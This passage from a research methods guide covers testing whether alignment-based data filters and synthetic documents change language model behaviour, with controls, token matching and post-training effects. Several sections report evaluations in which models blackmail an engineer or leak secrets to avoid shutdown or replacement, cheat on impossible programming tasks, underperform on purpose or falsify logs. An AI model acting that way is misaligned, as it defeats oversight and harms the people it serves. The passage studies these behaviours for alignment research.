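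| Model | No filtering (1,000 rows) | Forecast-based filter (756 rows) | Random deletion (756 rows) | Filter minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 | −3.16 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 | −0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 | +0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | too small to compare |

The filter beat random deletion on two models and lost to it on GPT-4.1. On Qwen3.6-27B, there was almost no misalignment to remove.

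The large gap on Qwen3.5-4B looks less impressive next to the unfiltered arm, because almost two-thirds of it comes from random deletion making the model worse, from 2.05 to 4.08, and only about a third from the filter making it better. This is odd because deleting rows at random leaves the mix of conversations roughly unchanged. Losing a quarter of its data may have hurt this small model, but on GPT-4.1, random deletion nearly halved the added misalignment. These opposite changes suggest that chance had a lot to do with both. Counting decreases as zero increases the effect of chance, since random ups and downs across the 15 categories don't cancel out and a noisier model gets a higher total.

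Chen and colleagues checked the GPT-4.1 result by having the forecaster make a second, independent selection. Random deletion still did better, so an unlucky first selection probably doesn't explain the result. The random deletion might have been lucky, and only more random draws could rule that out. They write that they have no tested explanation for the reversal.

All of these effects are small. Elsewhere, the researchers treat a shift of about 0.5 points as too small to matter for behavior. Compared with no filtering, the filter lowered misalignment by 1.13 points on Qwen3.5-4B, but only by 0.26 on Nemotron and 0.11 on GPT-4.1. An audit of GPT-4.1 with simulated conversations also found no clear advantage over unfiltered data.

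UltraChat contains little harmful content. When Chen and colleagues replaced 100 of the 1,000 rows with sycophantic business advice, their filter reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron. Keeping a random half of the rows did not help, as expected, because about a tenth of them were still sycophantic advice.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

Two arms with the same number of documents can contain very different amounts of text. If the flagged documents are mostly long stories, removing a thousand of them removes far more text than removing a thousand random web pages. The random arm should therefore match the number of tokens. In fine-tuning, even that may not be enough, because a common practice called loss masking trains the model to predict only the assistant's answers and uses the user's questions only as context.

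Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, ran into both problems. They tested whether a model learns compassion for animals better from documents, such as institutional reports, or from questions with compassionate answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents and another on about 2,500 questions with answers. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%.

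The two models trained on equal numbers of examples but very different numbers of relevant tokens. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million, and the model trained on questions and answers learned from 0.19 million, a ratio of about 27 to 1. The answers averaged only 74 tokens, and loss masking excluded the questions, while the documents were far longer and every token in them counted. The researchers acknowledge that this prevents them from attributing the result to the format alone, and describe it as a comparison of two whole training procedures.

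Matching the token counts would have required another compromise. Adding question-and-answer pairs until they matched the documents would take nearly 70,000 pairs, which would probably cover many more situations than the original 2,500. Training on the original pairs 27 times as often would add heavy repetition. Cutting the documents down to 0.19 million tokens would leave fewer than 100 of them, with much less variety. A study could run the first two versions. If the documents gave better results than the pairs in both, the amount of text would be a poor explanation for the difference.

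The study also identifies the model that writes the training documents as a confound, which is easy to overlook when researchers generate their own text. With identical templates, documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a test score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. Some of this difference could be chance, because each score came from a single training run, but a gap of 8 or 9 points is large enough that the same model should write the documents for every arm.

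### Matching topic and tone

The warehouse story is about AI as well as deception. To find out which of the two affects the model's behavior, a researcher could train one model without the stories in which an AI system deceives its owners, and another without the same number of tokens from stories about honest AI systems. If both removals change the model's behavior by the same amount, the deception did not cause the change.

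Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a control of this kind. They used the same procedure to generate documents on urban density, a topic they considered politically similar to animal welfare, and trained a second model on them. It scored 44.8% on the animal test, against 55.7% for the model trained on animal welfare. The difference of about 11 points can't come from training on this type of document in general. It could still come from training on any text about animals, compassionate or not, which they could have tested with neutral documents about animals.

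A stricter control uses matched pairs, in which the two documents are as similar as possible except for the scored property. Tice and colleagues' paired documents about aligned and misaligned AI are an example.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) extended the idea to sets of four. They tested whether a model's view of its users depends on what it has read about people who use AI. They did not use an alignment score. They wrote documents for the test and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a finished chat model, on them.

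Each set of four started from one plan, which fixed the task, the user's occupation, the genre, the length range, the outline and the names. Only the user's main motive changed. In one version the user wanted to help others, in another to advance their own career by fair means, in a third just to get the task done, and in the fourth to exploit people. A language model first screened the scenarios and rejected any in which one of the four motives was implausible, which left 1,625 of the 1,675. Each of the resulting collections had 12,358 training documents.

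The model trained on the exploitative version attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the original model and the models trained on the other three versions. Topic, genre and length can't explain this difference, because the four collections share them. Tone might explain it, since documents about manipulation and fraud are unpleasant to read, and a model trained on enough gloomy text might become suspicious regardless of what the text says about people.

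Kumar and colleagues needed two attempts to build a control for tone. For the first, they collected detached accounts of accidents and crimes. A judge rated the emotional tone of the trained models' replies from −2 to +2. The control model scored +1.03, the same as the original model, while the model trained on exploitative users scored −0.34. The control matched the unpleasant subject matter but didn't change the tone of the model's replies, so the researchers couldn't use it to test the effect of a change in tone.

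For the second attempt, the researchers had a language model write paired emotional accounts of good and bad luck that nobody had caused. In one pair, a late frost either just missed a vineyard or killed every bud in it overnight. The first batch of good-luck stories dwelled so much on the danger beforehand that a judge rated their tone almost neutral, at +0.10. After the researchers changed the instructions, the good-luck collection scored +1.63 and the bad-luck collection scored −1.69. Some version of "there was no one to blame" appeared in 64% of the bad-luck documents but only 14% of the good-luck ones, so the researchers deleted the phrase before training.

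Neither control model was nearly as suspicious as the model trained on documents about exploitative users. When asked to describe the user, the controls portrayed a manipulative person in 4% of descriptions, against 36% for that model. This is good evidence that a gloomy tone alone doesn't produce the effect. However, the comparison is imperfect because the luck stories were diaries, letters and local news features, while the main collections included research papers and help pages, and each control had one training run instead of three.

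Comparing matched documents tests whether a property matters, but not whether a judge's grades predict its effect. To test that too, the judge could grade both documents in each pair. If the grades predict the effect, the pairs with the largest differences in grade should also show the largest differences in effect when models train on them.

Researchers can also look for matches in an existing corpus. For each flagged document, they find the unflagged document closest to it in topic, length and quality, and remove these matches in the control arm. However, the closest match to a story about a deceptive machine may be another such story that the judge missed. The control would then remove harmful documents too, making the score look worse than it is.

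### Stratifying by quality

Stratifying the corpus can often replace matching documents one by one. It means dividing the corpus into groups, or strata, whose members are alike in some respect, and making comparisons within each group. To stratify by quality, researchers give every document a separate quality score, sort the corpus into bands by that score, and count the flagged documents in each band. The control arm then removes that number of documents at random from each band.

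Let W be the flagged documents, R a random selection of the same size, and R* a random selection with as many documents from each quality band as W. The ordinary removal contrast splits exactly into two parts:

M(D without W) − M(D without R) = [M(D without W) − M(D without R*)] + [M(D without R*) − M(D without R)].

The first bracket is the effect of choosing by alignment score among documents of similar quality. The second is the effect of removing more documents from some quality bands than from others, which a quality filter could do without an alignment rubric.

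Equivalently, the developer can shuffle the alignment scores within each band and then run the filter as usual. Every band keeps the same set of scores, but a document's score no longer carries any information about it beyond its quality band. Shuffling is more convenient when the developer weights or repeats documents by score, because the shuffled arm uses each weight as often as the unshuffled arm does.

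In an invented example, a corpus has 100,000 documents of equal length, half of them well written and half badly written. A judge grades them under an alignment rubric and flags 20,000. It tends to flag clumsy writing, so 18,000 of the flagged documents are badly written and 2,000 are well written. Suppose the grades are otherwise unrelated to how the documents affect the model in training. Training on badly written text makes the model's answers more careless, and the evaluation counts some careless answers as misaligned. The misalignment rate is 2% plus 0.2 percentage points for every percent of the data that is badly written.

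| Arm | Badly written documents left | Well-written documents left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 50,000 | 50,000 | 12% |
| Flagged documents removed | 32,000 | 48,000 | 10% |
| Random documents removed | 40,000 | 40,000 | 12% |
| Random documents removed, matched by quality | 32,000 | 48,000 | 10% |

The filter seems to lower the misalignment rate by 2 points compared with the ordinary random arm, but it has no effect compared with the quality-matched arm, so the whole improvement came from removing bad writing.

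The 2-point improvement is real and might satisfy a developer who only wants a better model. But a plain quality filter would have done at least as well, so the improvement does not show that the rubric identified text that teaches misalignment. It might also disappear on a corpus with little bad writing to remove.

Stratifying works only as well as the quality score does. In the example, two bands are enough because all the badly written documents are equally bad. In real data, the flagged documents may be the worst of the bad half, and the control would then need narrower bands. But narrow bands can run out of unflagged documents, especially when the researcher also stratifies by topic and length. Five quality bands, 24 topics and three length groups make 360 strata. If a judge has flagged every document in a stratum, the control has to remove the same documents as the filter, and that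 stratum contributes nothing to the comparison.

The quality score must also measure something different from the alignment score. A judge asked to rate the quality of a cruel but well-written story may lower its score because of the cruelty. Stratifying by that score would then hide part of the effect the test is meant to detect.

Vetter and colleagues tried to prevent this when they scored web documents for their study of misaligned personas. They told the judge to ignore how dark a text was when grading its quality, and to give two independent scores from 0 to 10. The quality score depended mostly on whether the text was coherent and made sense by itself, and less on whether it was complete and free of web menus and other clutter. The misalignment score measured whether the text promoted or normalized things like manipulation and abuse without condemning them.

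Their sample grades show the two scores coming apart:

| Text | Quality | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover web links with the tags "abuse" and "violence" | 1 | 0 |
| List of warning signs of emotional abuse | 7 | 0 |
| Survivor's account of escaping an abusive partner | 9 | 2 |
| Scene in which a man convinces a woman that she is imagining his control over her | 8 | 6 |

A similar pair of scores would work for stratifying. Vetter and colleagues' quality score would need some changes first, because it measures how well a text would serve as an assistant's answer, which depends partly on format. Requesting the two scores in separate prompts would probably also be safer, so that one can't influence the other.

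If the budget allows only one random arm, the quality-matched one is usually the better choice for testing an alignment rubric. It is also size-matched if the researcher counts tokens, and it can match topic and length too. But if the result is null, the researcher can't tell whether the filter did nothing or worked only by removing bad writing.

### Removing the top of one score before sorting by another

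When two scores overlap, another approach is to remove the documents that rank highest on one score and test whether the other still predicts anything. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) did this with simple measures of instruction data. One was the response ratio, the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt. Another was how similar in meaning an answer is to its prompt. The paper calls this "alignment", but it is unrelated to AI alignment, so "prompt similarity" is a clearer name.

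They sorted two public datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN, by each measure and split them into three bins with equal numbers of tokens. Then they fine-tuned a separate model on each bin and measured how well it predicted held-out examples. A high response ratio was the most reliable sign of useful data. High prompt similarity also looked useful on Natural Instructions, where the top bin did best. On FLAN the middle bin did best, which is strange if similarity itself helps.

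On both datasets, the best bin for prompt similarity was the one with the most examples that had long answers and short prompts, which may explain why the best bin differed between them. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the top similarity bin. On FLAN, 49.2% of such examples were in the middle bin and only 20.0% were in the top one.

To test this, Necula and colleagues removed the third of FLAN with the highest response ratios and sorted the rest by prompt similarity again. The middle bin lost its advantage. When they instead removed the third with the highest prompt similarity and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results barely changed. The response ratio therefore explained much of what prompt similarity had seemed to predict, while similarity explained little of what the response ratio predicted.

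The researchers trained one model per condition, so small differences could be due to chance. The response ratio's success also has a simpler explanation. The bins had equal numbers of tokens, but a bin with long answers and short prompts contains more answer tokens, which the researchers note provide the strongest learning signal. As with the animal documents, datasets that looked equal in size gave the models different amounts to learn from.

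The same procedure would work for an alignment score and a quality score, with four steps:

1. Remove the documents with the worst quality scores, then sort the rest by alignment score and train on each band.
2. Remove the documents with the worst alignment scores, then sort the rest by quality and train on each band.
3. Repeat both sorts after removing the same number of tokens at random.
4. Compare how much each score's effect shrinks.

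The random removals control for the effect of having less data. If the alignment score's effect shrinks much more after removing bad writing than after a random cut, while the quality score keeps its effect in the reverse test, then quality probably explains most of the alignment score's effect. This comparison is less reliable when the scores are strongly correlated, because they flag mostly the same documents. Removing the worst documents by one score then removes most of the worst by the other, and both effects shrink. Stratifying works better in that case, as long as each quality band contains both flagged and unflagged documents.

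### Format can matter as much as content

Vetter and colleagues tested content and format together. They had retrieved web documents about villains, domination and similar themes, and they fine-tuned chat models on these documents in two formats. In one, a language model cleaned up the human-written text but preserved its content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They repeated both with random web documents.

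The table gives the misalignment rates for 1,000 training examples at the same learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in parentheses.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text, random documents | 3.75% (66%) | 1.67% (37%) |
| Human-written text, retrieved documents | 2.29% (73%) | 4.58% (32%) |
| New questions and answers, random documents | 3.75% (9%) | 3.96% (9%) |
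| New questions and answers, retrieved documents | 6.25% (16%) | 10.42% (10%) |

The sinister content raised the misalignment rate on both models in the question-and-answer format. In the human-written format, it made no consistent difference, and many answers were too incoherent to be informative. A researcher who tested only the human-written text could have concluded that the content was harmless.

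The random documents also prevent the opposite mistake of attributing the whole effect to the villains. On Gemma 3, questions and answers based on random web pages produced 3.96%, compared with 10.42% for the full effect. Vetter and colleagues conclude that content accounts for the larger share of the effect. That holds for Gemma 3, but on Gemma 2, random pages produced more than half of the effect (3.75% out of 6.25%).

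Both the choice of model and the learning rate affect how often answers are misaligned, so the researchers compared retrieved and random documents separately for each of four combinations of model and learning rate, then pooled the comparisons. The odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with retrieved documents as with random ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5. The interval is probably too narrow, since it treats answers from the same fine-tuned model as independent.

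The experiment doesn't show why the new questions and answers had more effect. The reason could be their format, which differs from that of the web text, or their phrasing, since a language model wrote them from scratch and its phrasing may be easier for another model to learn from. Testing human-written questions and answers on the same themes would distinguish between the two explanations.

Format is worth matching whenever the flagged documents differ in format from the rest of the corpus. For example, chat transcripts with bad advice might get poor grades and also resemble the conversations that an assistant has later. If chat transcripts make up 30% of the flagged documents but only 2% of the corpus, the random arm should also take 30% of its tokens from chat transcripts.

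## Choosing the behavior to measure

A training test validates a score only for the behavior the test measures. Tice and colleagues used two kinds of multiple-choice test to compare a model trained on unfiltered data with one trained without most text about AI. On questions about what an AI system would do in high-stakes situations, the filtered model chose the misaligned option less often. On a personality test, it scored higher on negative traits such as psychopathy. The researchers suspect that it had learned too little about how AI systems should behave and was answering closer to chance. A developer who ran only one of these tests would keep or drop the filter depending on which test it was.

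The test should therefore measure the behavior that the rubric concerns. If a criterion flags documents about AI systems that deceive their owners and get away with it, the implied claim is that training on those documents makes a model more deceptive. Measuring how often the model insults people would test a different claim.

Even a test of the right behavior can give misleading results. The questions may resemble the training documents so closely that the model only has to repeat what it read. The judge that graded the documents may also grade the trained model's answers, so that answers matching the judge's preferences count as improvement. Post-training may also erase an effect that was clear in the base model.

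### The alignment pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues' January 2026 study is the main evidence that text about AI in pretraining changes how a model behaves. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on unfiltered data.

The researchers wrote a blocklist for the filtered model. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", were enough by themselves to remove a document. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" in the same document as "kills" or "dangerous". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with random repeats of the remaining ones to keep the dataset the same size.

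The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly when they faced high-stakes decisions, while the other's showed them behaving well in similar decisions. The documents took the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries.

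To measure behavior, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the model's own. The misaligned action would always help with a wide range of goals. Each model answered eight versions of every question, which differed in prompt wording and option order.

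The researchers generated the synthetic documents from the 2,671 questions that came from articles, blog posts and podcast transcripts. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-training results were measured without a system prompt.

| Training data | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
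|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered by blocklist | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding good examples changed the base model far more than removing text about AI did. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

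Part of the 14-point benefit of filtering on the article questions may come from the filtered model relying more on the content of the options. A model that always picks option A scores 50%, because the misaligned action is option A half of the time. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which would have pulled its score toward 50%.

The questions seem to measure obvious misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice to make them misaligned also chose the misaligned action much more often. That fine-tuning affected all four pretrained models, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems. If the researchers had chosen to measure resistance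 to emergent misalignment, the aligned documents would have looked useless.

### What a keyword filter can show about a graded rubric

The blocklist result shows that text about AI in an ordinary web corpus can affect how a model answers when told that it is an AI. If removing nearly all such text had no effect, there would be little reason for a rubric to grade depictions of AI systems.

But a blocklist sorts documents into only two groups, so it can't show whether a document graded 5 does more harm than one graded 3. It also largely ignores how the AI system behaves. It would remove the warehouse story, but also a story about a robot that rescues a crew from a dangerous fire. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to miss as little as possible. In a labeled sample, 230 documents showed AI systems or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, and the researchers designed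 the list to catch all of them while removing less than 10% of the training data. One document it flagged is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free networking course, followed by a guest's remark about genocidal conflict with another intelligent species.

A graded rubric could also improve on the 14 points. If depictions of well-behaved AI systems protect a model, a rubric that kept them and removed only depictions of AI systems behaving badly could do better than the blocklist. The rubric would do worse if any discussion of AI has much the same effect as those bad depictions.

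The two kinds of synthetic documents differ in what an alignment rubric grades, but even a crude rubric could probably tell them apart. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a judge would rank the more ambiguous documents found on the web.

Researchers could extend the blocklist experiment to test a rubric by training two more models. A judge would grade the flagged 9.30% of the data, and the researchers would train one model without the worst-graded third of the flagged text and the other without the best-graded third. Both thirds would be mostly text about AI, so a difference between the models would be better evidence that the grades matter.

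### Questions that resemble the training documents

For each article question, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI system took the aligned action and about as many in which it took the misaligned one. A model trained on these documents could do well by learning what AI systems choose in those particular situations.

When the researchers posted an early version of their results online, one reader guessed that much of the effect came from this closeness, and was surprised that more general stories about good AI systems had not worked better. The researchers had tried two collections of such stories in midtraining, one of which was classic fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The stories did much less to reduce misaligned choices than the documents generated from the questions.

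The researchers replied that the difference could be due to the density of direct description. Their main documents were short and described an AI system's conduct directly, while the stories were closer to novels and contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description. They planned further experiments to test this. In an appendix, they accept that the similarity between documents and questions may be the main cause.

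The results on the textbook questions partly answer the objection. The aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate on these questions from 40% to 6%. None of the documents came from these questions, so the trained model can't simply have memorized the right answer to each one. But the textbook questions closely resemble the article questions. The same model wrote both sets, in the same two-option format and about the same kinds of risk. The trained model was also familiar with the format from a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining. The aligned documents changed little on a test of general personality traits such as openness and extraversion, and the researchers take this as a sign that the documents' effect may be fairly narrow.

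Training on data that resembles the test can also hide a problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts at Anthropic to stop Claude models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted similar temptations. Training on ordinary responses lowered the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%, and training on responses that reasoned more carefully about ethics lowered it to about 3%. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit, so a developer who looked only at the dilemmas would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

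When the researchers increased the training conversations that resembled the test from about 30 million tokens to about 85 million, the misalignment rate on the dilemmas fell further, to about 1%. They matched that rate with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, even though these were much less like the test. The model trained on this smaller dataset also did better on the audit.

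Similarity between the test questions and the documents can also affect a test of existing web documents. A developer who has particular questions in mind may write a rubric that flags documents resembling them. The filter then removes the text that would have taught the model about the test scenarios, and the result is weaker evidence about the model's behavior elsewhere. To guard against this, the developer can include questions from sources that neither the rubric nor the training documents drew on, and vary the format and situation. The developer can also measure how similar each question is to the nearest flagged documents. If the effect appears only on the most similar questions, the developer should claim an effect only for questions of that kind.

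### OpenAI's follow-up on a larger model

OpenAI researchers tested how far the effect of these documents extends. They made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini after ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, about 340 million tokens in each case. The third version did not go through this stage.

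All three versions then went through the same post-training for reasoning, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. After this post-training, the three versions had similar general abilities.

| Test | Relation to the documents | Result |
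|---|---|---|
| Article questions | The documents came from these questions | Aligned documents best, no documents in the middle, misaligned documents worst |
| Textbook questions | Same format, different source | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Different format and mostly different situations | Aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results on five, and each did better on one of the others |
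| Agent tests | The model carries out tasks | No significant difference on average |

The chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to produce deceptive replies. The agent tests measured whether the model secretly broke rules, underperformed on purpose or cheated on impossible programming problems. The version trained on aligned documents did best on tests of collusion and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents.

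If the researchers had used only the multiple-choice questions, they would have confirmed the original finding on a more capable model. They describe the wider results as preliminary and suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, which is possible. But the documents did have an effect that survived post-training, since the multiple-choice results still came out in the expected order. The effect did not extend consistently to less similar behavior.

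### When aligned and misaligned documents both help

On the chat tests, both versions trained on documents did at least as well as the version trained without them. On two tests, including one about blackmail, the gains were substantial.

This pattern matters for an alignment score. If the behavior of the AI systems in the documents shaped the model, aligned documents should help and misaligned ones should hurt. If both help, the likelier cause is something they share, most obviously their topic. The researchers suggest that training on any documents about AI alignment made the subject more salient to the model.

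An addition test can separate these possibilities. Let B be the documents a score ranks best, W an equal amount of those it ranks worst on the same topic, and D the rest of the data. As before, M is the misalignment rate. The effect of the scored direction is

M(D plus B) − M(D plus W),

and the effect that the two sets share is

½ [M(D plus B) + M(D plus W)] − M(D).

Suppose the misalignment rate is 20% without the documents and 12% with either the aligned or the worst-scoring ones. The direction then has no effect, and the shared effect is −8 points. A developer who tested only the aligned documents would credit the score with an 8-point improvement, even though the worst-scoring documents produce the same one.

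The shared effect may not come from the documents' topic. The version without documents skipped a stage of training, so extra training of any kind could have made a difference. Training another version on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would control for this. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* included such a control, a third model trained on an equal amount of general text. OpenAI's researchers also suggest that documents about alignment might make a model better at recognizing when someone is testing it, which would improve its test results without changing how it behaves at other times.

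### Document training that changed unlike behavior

Anthropic's experiments from May 2026 show that training documents can affect behavior that looks quite different from what they describe. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or similar traps, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

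Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that explained a written specification of their intended behavior, then fine-tuned them on short conversations. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent, learned from the messages that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training seeds. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result.

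This test had a very different format from the training data but a similar theme. The specification gave guidance on self-preservation and discussed how fear of termination can distort judgment, and the test threatened the model with replacement. Because a test can differ from the training text in several ways, such as format or theme, a study should report which ones changed.

Topic alone probably doesn't explain all of Li and colleagues' results. They also compared three specifications that shared the same five rules, using equal amounts of training data. Adding either explanations or more detailed rules lowered the misalignment rate further. Explanations also reduced how often Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions, from 20% to 2%. Topic is harder to rule out as the explanation for the effects of Kutasov and colleagues' stories, because the baseline skipped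 the document stage and no model trained on stories about badly behaved AI systems.

Several differences could explain why these effects carried over to agent tasks when OpenAI's did not. The Anthropic documents gave reasons for good behavior, and the fine-tuning that followed was often designed to reinforce it. OpenAI used fictional scenarios and deliberately left out safety training. None of these experiments had a judge score existing documents, so they show that some text can change behavior on tasks unlike the text, but not that an alignment score can identify such text.

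### Using one judge for documents and answers

Suppose a judge gives sarcastic documents worse alignment scores than they deserve. Filtering by those scores removes the documents, and a model trained on the remaining data is less sarcastic. If the same judge then grades the model's answers, it rates them as more aligned, even if the model deceives people as often as one trained on the unfiltered data.

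*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on search and other information retrieval systems, calls this problem circularity. An evaluator's preferences influence how a system is built, and the same evaluator then gives the system a higher score for an improvement that users might not notice. The paper recommends human annotators as an independent check.

One experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash graded a model's answers both during reinforcement learning and in the evaluation. The average score it gave on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When the researchers generated new answers from the model before and after training and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the average rose from 0.772 to 0.795, a gain about 40% smaller. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 under the original judge but only from 25 to 26 under the independent one.

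Some of this difference could be chance, since there were so few prompts. Reinforcement learning also pushes a model toward a judge's preferences much more directly than filtering documents does, so a filter probably causes less inflation. But a filter's real effect may also be small, in which case even slight inflation could account for much of the apparent benefit.

Switching to another model is the simplest safeguard, but it may not be enough, because two models from the same developer may share many preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines contamination that arises when a judge is related to the source of the training data, and finds that judges have difficulty detecting it. A model from another developer is therefore a safer grader.

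The two judges should also use different rubrics. If the document rubric doesn't cover false statements that seem harmless, the filter will leave them in. A second judge with the same rubric will miss similar statements in the trained model's answers, and both the documents and the answers will score well. People should also grade a random sample of answers without knowing which arm each came from.

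The best safeguard is to measure an outcome that doesn't need a judge's opinion. With OpenAI's impossible programming problems, for example, a model can pass the tests only by cheating. A researcher can also check whether a model altered a log file or sent a confidential email.

Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge either, but they can be circular in another way. Tice and colleagues used the same pair of actions to define the right answer to a question and to generate the documents about it. If the wrong action in a pair is labeled as aligned, the model will learn that action from the documents and the test will count it as correct.

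### Effects that post-training erases or reveals

Tice and colleagues' results show how much post-training can matter. On the article questions, the benefit of the blocklist shrank from 14 points in the base models to 4 points in the finished assistants. The benefit of adding aligned documents shrank proportionally less, from 36 points to 22. When the system prompt told the finished models that they were AI assistants, the blocklist's benefit was about 10 points instead of 4. The model trained on misaligned documents ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, a reversal that nobody could have predicted from base-model tests.

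Post-training also changed which way of adding the aligned documents looked best. The base model chose the misaligned action 1% of the time when the researchers added the documents only in a final billion tokens of training, and 9% when they added them throughout. After post-training, the rates were 15% for the late addition and 13% for adding them throughout. A developer who compared only base models would have preferred the late addition.

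The type of post-training can determine whether an effect survives. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general assistance examples from Dolly and another on 5,000 programming examples. On 30 English questions about animal welfare, the model scored 60.2% before fine-tuning, 35.7% after the general assistance training and 65.2% after the programming training. The increase after the programming training was not significant.

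Helpfulness training may have erased the model's compassion, or it may have made its answers worse in general. The second explanation is plausible because the model's score also fell by 33 points on the benchmark's control questions and from 58.0% to 46.4% on a broader English test of moral reasoning. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to give the same helpfulness training to an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the compassion texts. Some of the texts' benefit would have survived if this model then scored much lower than the compassion model, but none if the two scored the same.

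Very little conflicting data may undo an effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%.

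In conversation, the two versions showed about the same knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A test based on what the models said about their values would have missed almost all of the change in their behavior.

Post-training can also reveal an effect that was hard to see before. Li and colleagues trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, the first in terms of affordability and the second in terms of American culture. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first model tended to favor affordable options in areas such as art and transportation, and the second tended to agree with pro-American political opinions. These tendencies were weaker in models trained on the documents but not the conversations. A null result in a base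 model therefore doesn't prove that the documents had no effect on the assistant later trained from it.

The safeguard is to give every arm the same post-training and measure behavior both before and after. Let P stand for post-training. The removal contrast, with W again the flagged documents and R the random ones, becomes

M(P(D without W)) − M(P(D without R)).

A second kind of post-training is worth including if the budget allows, because results from one may not carry over to another. In a variant of the charter experiment on a Gemma model, midtraining raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points when it was followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when it was followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However,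 that training targeted harmlessness, so it was less likely to work against the documents.

Tests after post-training should cover more than chat. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite a 2025 finding that attempts to correct emergent misalignment with further fine-tuning did not generalize beyond chat-like situations. An assistant that seems to have lost a bad tendency in conversation may therefore still show it when given tools and a task.

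### A ladder of evaluations

A single test can't show how far an effect extends, so it makes sense to use several, each further from the training documents than the last. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* took this approach with Gemini 3 Flash. The fine-tuning data consisted of single replies to people asking for difficult advice. Each of the four tests differed from that data in at least one known way, such as a longer conversation, the use of tools, or a user who kept applying pressure.

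The table applies the idea to the criterion about AI systems that deceive their owners, with the nearest test first.

| Step | Example | What a difference between arms would suggest |
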